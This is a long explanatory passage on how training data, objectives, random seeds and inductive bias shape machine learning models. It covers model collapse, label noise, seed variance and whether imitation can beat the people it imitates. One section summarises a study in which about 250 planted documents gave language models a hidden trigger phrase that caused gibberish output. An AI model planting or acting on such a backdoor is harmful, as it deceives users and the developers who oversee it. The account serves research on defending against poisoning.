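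Pretraining needs no labels, but the text can still be bad. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing and colleagues tested junk from social media by continuing the pretraining of four existing language models on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition was short, very popular posts, which they compared with long, unpopular ones. The second was sensational or superficial content. They used the same amount of text in each case, so only the kind of text differed.

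The models got worse as the proportion of junk in the extra text increased. When junk was defined by popularity, going from no junk to all junk lowered the score on a set of school science questions from 74.9 to 57.2. The score for picking out the most common words in a long passage fell from 84.4 to 52.3. The models also increasingly skipped steps in their reasoning. More training on clean text and on examples of following instructions repaired only some of the damage.

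The posts could do this without being false. They were all short and catchy, so adding more of them only pushed the model further in the same direction. The models were small, however, and no developer would train a model only on popular tweets. The experiment shows that junk text can do lasting harm, but it does not measure how much harm the junk in an ordinary training mixture does.

Another worry is that models will increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which was one of Borella's reasons for expecting progress to stall. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, published in Nature. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text, a measure of how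 badly a model predicts it, rose from about 20 to 28 in later models. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Part of the cause is that rare things disappear. Suppose 1% of articles are about churches, and a model generates 100 articles that each have the same 1% chance of being about one. The chance that none is about a church is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no articles about churches to learn from, and no later model can recover the topic. A random sampling error has then become a shared error, because every later model inherits it.

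The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), arguing that generated text should be added to the original data instead of replacing it, because people do not delete the old internet whenever a model writes something new. They mathematically analysed a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replaced the last, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model had ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times that of the first model.

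The error has a limit because each round's new data make up a smaller share of the total. By the tenth round they are a tenth of it, so their errors count for a tenth as much. The measure of error squares this, which makes it a hundredth. The total is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, and with models that generated molecules or pictures of faces, replacing the old data each round also made the models worse, while accumulating data prevented the collapse.

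These results are compatible. Training on model output is ruinous if that output replaces the original data, but tolerable if the original data is kept. A developer who has kept a good collection of human writing is therefore much safer than one who has to collect all their data anew from a web full of generated text.

### Planted errors

A person planting errors, unlike a random process, can choose them to steer the learner toward a particular rule. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how many bad examples a learner could tolerate if an adversary who knew everything about it chose them. They proved that the proportion of planted examples must be less than ε/(1 + ε) for a learner to get its error rate below ε whatever kind of examples it faces.

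An email example illustrates the proof. A learner receives one stream of genuine mail and one of spam, and an adversary has planted some of the messages in each. The learner can already classify everything except invoices and newsletters. Either invoices are genuine and newsletters are spam, or the reverse. Among the messages that weren't planted, the genuine type makes up a fraction ε of the genuine stream, and the other type makes up a fraction ε of the spam stream. If invoices are genuine, the adversary plants newsletters in the genuine stream and invoices in the spam stream.

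If the planted proportion is β, the genuine stream now contains honest invoices in the proportion (1 − β)ε and planted newsletters in the proportion β. These are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), and the stream then looks exactly as it would if newsletters were genuine and the adversary had planted invoices. The same is true of the spam stream. The learner can only guess which kind of email is genuine, and more data will not help because the adversary plants the same proportion of it.

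For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1% planted examples, and for a target of 1% it is just under 1%. Kearns and Li found that, for the kinds of rule they studied, a learner can succeed if the proportion of planted examples is less than a quarter of the target error, though it might need an impractical amount of computing. These results assume a worst case, and few real attackers know as much as the one Kearns and Li assumed. Still, the customs official could cope with 45% of verdicts being wrong at random by inspecting more travellers, whereas against a capable adversary the error in the result can be about as large as the proportion of bad data.

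A small number of bad documents can damage a language model trained on hundreds of millions. In 2025 Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reported this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones more text, and planted documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. About 250 documents were enough for every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected, even though the planted documents made up far less than a thousandth of one per cent of its training data.

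This is consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, in which errors are weighted by how often they come up. Failures on a phrase that never occurs in ordinary use add nothing to the average error, so a model can have a very low average and still fail every time somebody types the phrase. Averaging removes an error only if other data contradicts it. Extra clean text probably did not help because none of it contained the phrase, so none of it contradicted the planted documents.

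Souly and colleagues chose a fault that was easy to measure and did little harm. Their models worked normally until the phrase appeared in their input, as an attacker would want. This is evidence that flawed data can do more than make a system less capable. The result does not show that more dangerous faults would be as easy to plant, or that they would survive the later stages of training.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

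*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) tests whether bad text always makes a model worse, in which case developers should remove as much of it as they can before pretraining. Li and colleagues pretrained a series of language models, each with about a billion parameters, on ordinary web text and varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They increased the posts from 0% to 25% of the mixture while keeping the amount of ordinary text the same.

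Consistent with the maxim, the models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text. But the researchers could detect toxicity more accurately from the activity inside these models, as though the models had formed a clearer concept of it. The researchers then found the direction in each model's internal activity associated with toxic text and pushed the activity the other way while the model generated text. After this correction, the model with about 10% toxic data was less toxic than the one with none, and it lost less of its general ability. With much more than 10%, the advantage shrank.

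Graham's spam filter also needed junk, but its junk was labelled. These models learned to separate toxic text from the rest without labels, and the researchers then used that separation to correct the models. A company that trained on 4chan and skipped the correction would have made its model worse. The models were small by current standards, and the study covered only one kind of bad text. The study still undermines the idea that anyone can judge a dataset without knowing what the developer will do after training on it.

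### What an auditor can check

An auditor who wants to know whether the errors in a dataset are random or shared should start by asking who made the labels, and whether more than one person labelled each example. Published research often does not say. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined a random sample of 200 papers on applied machine learning from 2013 to 2018. In 45 of them, the researchers appeared to have collected new labels from people. Of these 45:

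- 42% did not say who the labellers were.
- 84% gave no details of how the labellers were trained.
- 69% did not say whether several people had labelled the same items, and only 13% said that they had done so for every item.
- 11% linked to the labelled data.

The sample is small and predates today's language models, so it cannot show what developers do now. But the missing information matters because nobody can measure how often labellers disagree if only one person labelled each item. Geiger and colleagues followed their own advice and had at least four people label every paper. Even after training, the labellers all gave the same first answer only 48% of the time on average. Most disagreements arose because somebody had missed a detail in a long paper, and discussion resolved them.

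Like agreement between labellers, a high test score is reassuring only if the result could have been different. Developers usually test a system on data they set aside before training, which contains the same shared errors as the rest. Geiger and colleagues describe a system whose makers said it could recognise criminals from their faces with high accuracy. Critics pointed out that the photographs of criminals came from prison files and the others from professional profiles, where people tend to smile. The system had probably learned to detect smiles, and the test could not have revealed this because its photographs came from the same sources. An auditor should therefore ask for test data from a separate source.

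Reading a random sample of the data takes little time and often reveals problems. Zhu and Kang discovered from only 20 examples that something was wrong with an influential dataset. Someone who checks 100 random examples and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. Random sampling does not work for planted errors, because a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss 250 documents among millions. To check for those, the auditor has to find out where the data came from, who could have added to it, and whether anyone kept a record of changes.

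If the labels come from AI models, the auditor can look for contradictions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of models about statements such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and the auditor can count the error without knowing which one is false. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error.

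The check finds only some of the shared errors. Suppose two models consider 100 such pairs of statements and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten they also accept the true one, and the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four they reject the true statement, so their answers look just like confident, correct ones. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 models, up to 37% of the statements that two models agreed on were false, and contradictions proved that at least 11% were. Choosing models from different families helped little. In one comparison it reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the proportion of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

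Some of these checks are becoming legal duties in the European Union. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) explains that the article requires data to be relevant to the system's purpose, representative, complete and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Developers must also look for biases in the data and take steps to reduce them.

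The requirements cover much more than wrong labels. A hiring system trained on one office's past decisions could fail to meet them even if every label were right, because its data would be as unrepresentative as the Hewlett-Packard emails. Article 10 gives less detail on how to measure any of this. Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people who work with data in the EU and found gaps between current practice and what the rules require. Respondents wanted better tools and closer work with lawyers.

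The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 10. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this date in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties would start by December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendments were still awaiting adoption when Wang and colleagues wrote in February 2026, so an auditor should check the current text of the Act before telling a company which date applies.

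## Listing what shapes a model besides its data

An auditor could check every label in a dataset, find no errors, and still not know what a model trained on it will do. Suppose a spam filter looks only at ten yes-or-no features of each message, such as whether it contains the word "click" and whether the sender is in the user's address book. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations, and the training data has correct labels for 1,000 of them. A rule that fits all 1,000 labels can still classify each of the other 24 combinations as spam or not spam, so 2^24, or 16,777,216, different rules fit the data.

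For each of the 24 combinations, exactly half of those rules label it spam. A filter that picked a rule at random would therefore get 12 of the 24 right on average. Only 301 of the rules, about one in 56,000, get at least 22 right.

Real filters do better than this because every learning method prefers some rules to others. Its preference among the rules that fit the data is its **inductive bias**. For instance, a method might prefer rules that depend on few features. Only 472 of the possible ways to sort the 1,024 combinations depend on two features or fewer, and any two of those disagree on at least 256 combinations. Two rules that both fit the company's labels can disagree on at most 24, so at most one of the 472 can fit. If one does, the method will pick it over the 16,777,215 other rules that fit. It will then be right about the unlabelled combinations if spam really depends on two features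 or fewer, but the labels cannot prove that it does.

The labels in this example cover an unusually large share of the possible combinations. With 30 features there would be more than a billion combinations, and 1,000 labels would cover about one in a million. Many simple rules could then fit all the labels.

### Where the preference comes from

Part of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, the fixed plan that determines how its adjustable numbers combine. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer networks added perfectly at the lengths used in training but failed at 40 digits, however wide the networks were. Some three-layer networks succeeded at 40 digits.

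The objective also shapes a model, even when the data stay the same. Suppose four deliveries took one day each, a fifth took eleven, and a system has to give customers a single estimate. The best estimate is three days (the mean) if the objective is to minimise the average squared error, but one day (the median) if it is to minimise the average size of the error.

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the numbers during training, and its settings include how large the adjustments are and when they stop. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters on worked solutions to maths problems. The model's score on a coding test fell from 37.5 to 15.5 after 20 steps of training, then rose to 48.2 after 160. The score fell and then rose in all three runs. Someone who stopped training at step 20 might well have blamed the data for the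 drop.

Chance also shapes a model. Software generates a network's starting numbers and the order of its examples from a number called the random seed, so researchers can repeat a training run and change only the seed. In reinforcement learning, chance events early in training can also affect later examples, because a program that learns by playing against itself produces its own training data.

After training, a model's behaviour still depends on how people use it. The same model can detect spam or write it, depending on the prompt. *LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to develop a prompt that steers a question-answering model without changing its weights. The amount of computation also matters. By the logic of the jury theorem, a user who runs a question 100 times and takes the most common answer is more likely to be right than one who takes the first answer, as long as the right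 answer comes up more often than any wrong one.

### One hundred copies of one language model

To find out how much the seed alone matters, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). Every copy started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting numbers of the small final layer that gives the answer.

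The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of questions on average. A second test used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, the copies scored between 0% and 66.2%, with an average of 19%.

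Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best copy had not mastered the distinction, and the worst was consistently applying the wrong rule. The standard test could not reveal this because its questions came from the same source as the training examples, where the shortcut usually works.

For the reflection claim, the results rule out the idea that data and objective alone determine what a model does. They do not show that the copies had different goals, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

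### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in many other kinds of system. They call a training procedure **underspecified** when it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

Comparing copies of a model that differ only in their random seed can help show whether a failure comes from a flaw in the data. For example, some doctors draw in ink around moles they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier trained on photographs of those moles can learn to look for ink. Training favors this in every copy, because the ink does predict the label in the training photographs. If the copies fail in different ways, the more likely explanation is that the data allowed more than one solution.

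D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. The standard deviation in accuracy between copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

They also pretrained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task that required working out which person a pronoun referred to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers also measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation was 0.26 for some models and as high as 0.51 for others. Models that relied more on gender were not noticeably more accurate, so a developer who trained several copies and checked them could choose a less stereotyped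 one with almost no loss of accuracy.

Two of the systems tested were meant for medical use. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from a model for diagnosing skin conditions was weaker, because although its accuracy on particular skin types varied between copies, chance could explain the variation for most types.

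### How much seeds matter in newer models

Average scores usually vary little from seed to seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports training a model with 3 billion parameters from three different seeds, with average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks. Individual results were less reliable. The study tested whether a warm-up on artificial text helps, and on one grammar test the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher who had run only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

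Models with the same score can also get different questions right. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, the largest public collection of this kind, with ten runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent at each size except in two runs whose error had spiked during training. But agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, 0.5 means that they agree on about 62%.

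The random seed can determine whether a model learns a skill at all. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of an existing half-billion-parameter model with 80 different random seeds, then trained each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored close to 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the rest did at least as well as guessing. This split disappeared when the share of questions rose above 20%, or when the model was three times as large.

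Larger models often depend less on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the PolyPythias models to study a simple skill, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while every copy with 160 million parameters or more did, though at different points in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, while those of small models never did.

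There are exceptions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. The larger model's error rate varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points, compared with 0.80 for the smaller model. The smaller model's best runs on one set of questions were barely better than average on another, so much of its variation came from which questions happened to be in the test.

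The effect of the random seed also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was about 4 points on one language task and 0.3 on another. Many published comparisons ignore this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran its own training with new seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. It concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its tests to detect.

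Yang and Park (November 2026) traced the effect of the seed to what happens inside a model in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 copies of a very small transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distances between them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned the copies to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only in the Americas or only in the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two.

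The copies had finished pretraining with nearly equal error, but their best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Picking copies for low pretraining error would not have helped much, because only 2 of the 27 with the lowest error were among the 15 that scored 30% or more. The starting numbers alone did not explain the high scores either, because when the researchers combined the starting numbers of one run with the example order of another, the original scores did not predict the new ones.

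Yang and Park then trained two weak copies to imitate a strong one. Imitating its outputs left them at about 7%, but imitating its internal activity raised them to 28% and 27%. The copies already gave similar answers to most pretraining questions, so the important difference was in how they represented the cities internally. They repeated the experiment with two real language models, of 160 million and 410 million parameters, and again found that imitating internal activity could transfer the benefit from one copy to another.

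The models in these pretraining experiments are much smaller than the best commercial models, any of which would be extremely expensive to train 100 times. The trend with size suggests that a large model's broad abilities depend little on its seed. The trend is weaker evidence about behaviour in unusual situations, which average scores barely measure.

### The dispute over biased data in 2020

Developers choose most of the influences on a model other than the seed. In June 2020, people argued publicly about how much those choices matter. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. Someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the same system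 trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to The Gradient, which collected the exchange, LeCun answered that he would have written "only when data is biased" if he had meant that. Like "garbage in, garbage out", his original tweet left open the possibility of bad output from good data, so on this point it was consistent with Gebru's. He also listed other causes, including the architecture, the objective and how people deploy a system. But he still thought data was the main source of bias in modern systems, because networks now learn for themselves which features to use.

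Other researchers disputed this. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that if a system learned from the whole American population, an objective based on average error would make almost everyone look white, while one based on the median might make more people look black. He offered no experiment, but the delivery example shows how the choice of objective could matter. LeCun suggested balancing how often a network sees each group during training, and another researcher pointed out that doing so is a choice about the algorithm.

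LeCun had a good case for blaming unbalanced data in PULSE itself, since its creators blamed it too. After they retrained PULSE on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race still ranged only from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a report in the newsletter The Batch.

Gebru's objection also went beyond algorithms. In a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, she said that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", because it is also about society. A letter in the same issue of The Batch, *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, describes a hypothetical system that lenders build from perfectly unbiased data. Better data will not protect borrowers if the system's objective is harmful to them.

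The following year, Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, criticised the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset, which is the reflection claim applied to fairness. One of her examples is the length of training, which can affect accuracy for groups that are rare in the data. Another is differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any individual in its training data, typically by capping the influence of each example and adding noise. This can drown out a pattern that appears in only a few examples.

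Hooker did not deny that data can be biased, but she argued that changing the design may be less work than collecting comprehensive data. As *Bias in the Machine* summarises her view, fixing the data requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will lead to harm and to have complete and reliable labels for them, but they seldom have either the knowledge or the labels.

### Why similar models often agree

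A training method is more likely to find some rules than others, even among those that fit the data, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came close to treating all such rules as equally likely in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might come out differently each time developers trained it. The writer Zack Davis, who also thinks that advanced AI could well kill everyone, objects to arguments of this kind because nobody can predict which rule training will find by counting the rules that would pass a test, without knowing the method's inductive bias.

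Neural networks appear to favour simple rules. One explanation is that a simple rule can be produced without setting the network's parameters as exactly, so more of the possible settings produce it and training is more likely to find one of them. Davis also points out that companies successfully adjust language models by reinforcing answers people approve of, which would be hard to explain if training on the same data gave wildly different results each time.

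He also cites a 2018 finding that researchers could gradually change the numbers of one trained network into those of another, separately trained one without making performance much worse along the way. This suggests that the two networks had found similar solutions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result for text classifiers. The error rose sharply on the straight path between some pairs of models. The models fell into clusters, and on one task those in one cluster largely ignored word order while those in another used syntax. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that these clusters closely match the split between the better and worse of McCoy's 100 copies.

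The two findings are compatible, because the paths in the 2018 work could curve. But the clusters show that models with similar scores can follow different rules, even though all were trained with methods that favour simplicity.

A simple rule may also not be the one developers wanted. For example, the rule that a sentence implies anything made from its own words is much simpler than English grammar. People who replied to Davis made this point about AI in general. He agreed that developers may not know which data would produce the behaviour they want, but he considers that a different problem from results that change with every run.

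Training several copies helps detect only the second problem. McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 copies on questions such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". The best copy got 4% right. The copies agreed almost completely because they shared the error. Copies of an agent trained with correct rewards could also agree because they had all learned the same wrong goal.

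## Checking whether a model can outperform the people it imitates

Data and objective do not fully determine what a model does, but they might still limit how well it does it. The claim that a model cannot do better than its examples is most plausible for a system that learns only by imitation, as a language model does in pretraining. Pretraining scores the model on how well it predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes, and nobody marks which passages are right.

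### The data processing inequality

The best argument for a ceiling comes from information theory. Suppose *W* is a fact about the world, *X* is the data someone has collected about it, and *Y* is anything a computer works out from *X* without another look at the world. The **data processing inequality** is the theorem that:

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another, measured in bits. No processing can make *Y* contain more information about *W* than *X* did. If a photograph is too blurred to distinguish one face from another, no program can recover the right face. Given a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, PULSE could only supply a plausible face, and it drew a white man's. A language model also cannot work out what a stranger had for breakfast if nothing in its data depends on what the stranger ate.

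But the limit applies to the whole dataset, and a dataset can contain far more information than any one example in it. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. Someone who is right with probability *a*, whichever answer is true, supplies this many bits:

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

Answering the question with certainty takes one bit of information. A person who is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits. If their errors are independent, the majority of 101 such people is right about 98% of the time, so its answer provides about 0.86 bits, nearly 30 times as much. This is consistent with the inequality because the 101 answers together contain at least that much information. The inequality therefore does not support the versions of the ceiling claim that compare a system with its average or best example.

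The theorem also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. The number 8,051 is 83 × 97, and in the theorem's terms anyone who has the product already has both factors. But factoring a long enough number by any published method would take more computing power than anyone has. Someone who did find the factors would have learned something useful, even though the number of bits of information would not have changed.

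### What computation can add

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a theory on this gap. They argue that results like the data processing inequality seem to forbid too much because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer learns nothing from running a program it already has. Real observers have to run the program to learn what it produces, and what they can learn from data depends on how much computation they can do.

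Their measure, **epiplexity**, is the amount of structure that an observer with a fixed computing budget can learn from some data. To define it, they take the model that runs within the budget and gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that model, and the rest of the description is what looks random to this observer.

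The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours' states. For each of three equally short rules, the researchers applied the rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With another, the last row looked random and the models made no progress. The third rule produced patterns that were complicated but partly predictable, and the models kept slowly improving and absorbed a lot of structure.

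Finzi and colleagues also discuss John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Someone with enough computing power can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times. Someone without it needs shortcuts, such as recognising gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid, and knowing their speed and what happens when they collide. A description of these shapes and how they behave is much longer than the rule and appears nowhere in it.

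They have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, but an experiment with the third of their one-dimensional rules supports the idea. Models that had to predict the last row directly learned more structure as they were given more compute. Above a certain amount of compute, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, probably because it had enough compute to apply the simple rule. At that point, the measured structure suddenly dropped.

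A murder mystery is an example closer to ordinary text. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. A model that predicts the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues, which the novelist never had to do. Finzi and colleagues built a mathematical version in which a program generated sequences from a table of probabilities, and they gave a model only part of the table. The model learned to infer the missing part from the sequences, a step the program did not contain.

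They also trained models on chess games with the final position written either after the moves or before them. In classical information theory, the order makes no difference. But the models that saw the final position first had to infer how the game could have reached it. These models learned more structure, and after fine-tuning they were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

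This answers the objection that imitation cannot produce abilities that weren't used to make the data. It does not show that the resulting ability is better than a person's, since many readers also guess the murderer. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, and some of that structure may be useless for the task.

### Choosing the most probable answer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* when an imitator can beat the people it imitates. In their basic setup, an expert chosen at random from a group answers each question. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do, so its score is the average of theirs. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, it will be right 60% of the time. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so a perfect imitator never beats the best expert, which proves the ceiling claim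 for this setup.

It stops being true if the model always gives its most probable answer. Developers can bring this about without further training by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most probable one.

Suppose a chess player faces positions with four possible moves, one of them best. Half the time the player finds the best move, and the other half they pick one of the four at random. They are right 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the time, and they play each of the three bad moves 12.5% of the time. A model that learns only from this player and imitates them perfectly is also right 62.5% of the time. But the best move is always the most probable one, so if the model instead always chooses the most probable move, it is right every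 time.

A slightly higher temperature gives part of the benefit. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The best move starts out five times as probable as each bad one, so at a temperature of 0.5 it becomes 25 times as probable, and the model chooses it 25/28 of the time, or about 89%.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for experts with different strengths. Suppose every position has four possible moves, and one player always finds the best move in openings but guesses in endgames, while another does the reverse. Each is right 62.5% of the time on an equal mix of openings and endgames. When their moves are pooled, the best move is still the most probable one in every position, because one player always chooses it and the other's guesses are spread evenly over all four moves.

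Lowering the temperature works like the majority vote among labellers. It removes the errors that people make at random, but it makes the errors that most of them share more frequent. Suppose five players supply the data, and three of them respond to a trap with the same wrong move while the other two find the right reply. A model that imitates the group perfectly plays the wrong move 60% of the time. A model that always chooses the most probable move plays it every time, although two of the players never did.

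### What happened in chess

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games, without giving them a view of the board or the rules. Each network learned only from the games of players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then rated the networks by playing each one 300 times against a standard chess program at three levels of strength. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

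At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings near 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score well over 90% of the points against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 was therefore much stronger than any player it learned from, but only at low temperatures.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. At low temperature, the network trained on the weakest players had a 39.95% chance of winning from an average position, up from 37.8%, but in some positions its chances improved by more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonable moves and then loses the game with one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a particular blunder is rarely the most common move.

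The network trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In the positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves varied less, so there was less disagreement for a vote to average out. This is only a hypothesis, but it suggests that imitation has a ceiling even with this method. That ceiling was above the best player in two of the three datasets but far below the world's best players.

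Zhang and colleagues write that they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, "but just denoising of errors". Denoising can still matter a great deal in long tasks, because hardly anyone can reliably get every step right, even when they could do each step on its own. Someone with a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps completes all 100 correctly about 37% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they succeed about 90% of the time.

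### Combining what different people know

Some of the same researchers later described other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish denoising, which removes random errors, from selection, in which the model draws on whoever knows the subject, and generalisation, in which it combines knowledge that no single person has. To test all three, they invented a world of fictional people and places, so that a model could not already know the answers, and generated text from simulated experts who each knew some of the facts.

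In the denoising test, each expert knew as few as 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. As with the mislabelled digits, the model could learn the right answer as long as it was more common than any one wrong answer.

Selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an equal mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field and 10% in the other's, a perfect imitator scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, without any change of temperature. The theorem that a perfect imitator never beats the best expert assumes that every expert is equally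 likely to answer any question, so it does not apply here. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects.

This is how a chatbot can discuss both contract law and Dostoevsky. It helps less on topics where most of the writing comes from people who know little, because a common misconception is then still the most probable answer.

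Generalisation was harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed two facts from different experts, as when one person knows where someone was born and another knows who was mayor of that town. A model with a billion parameters recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. More varied rephrasings of the training text raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

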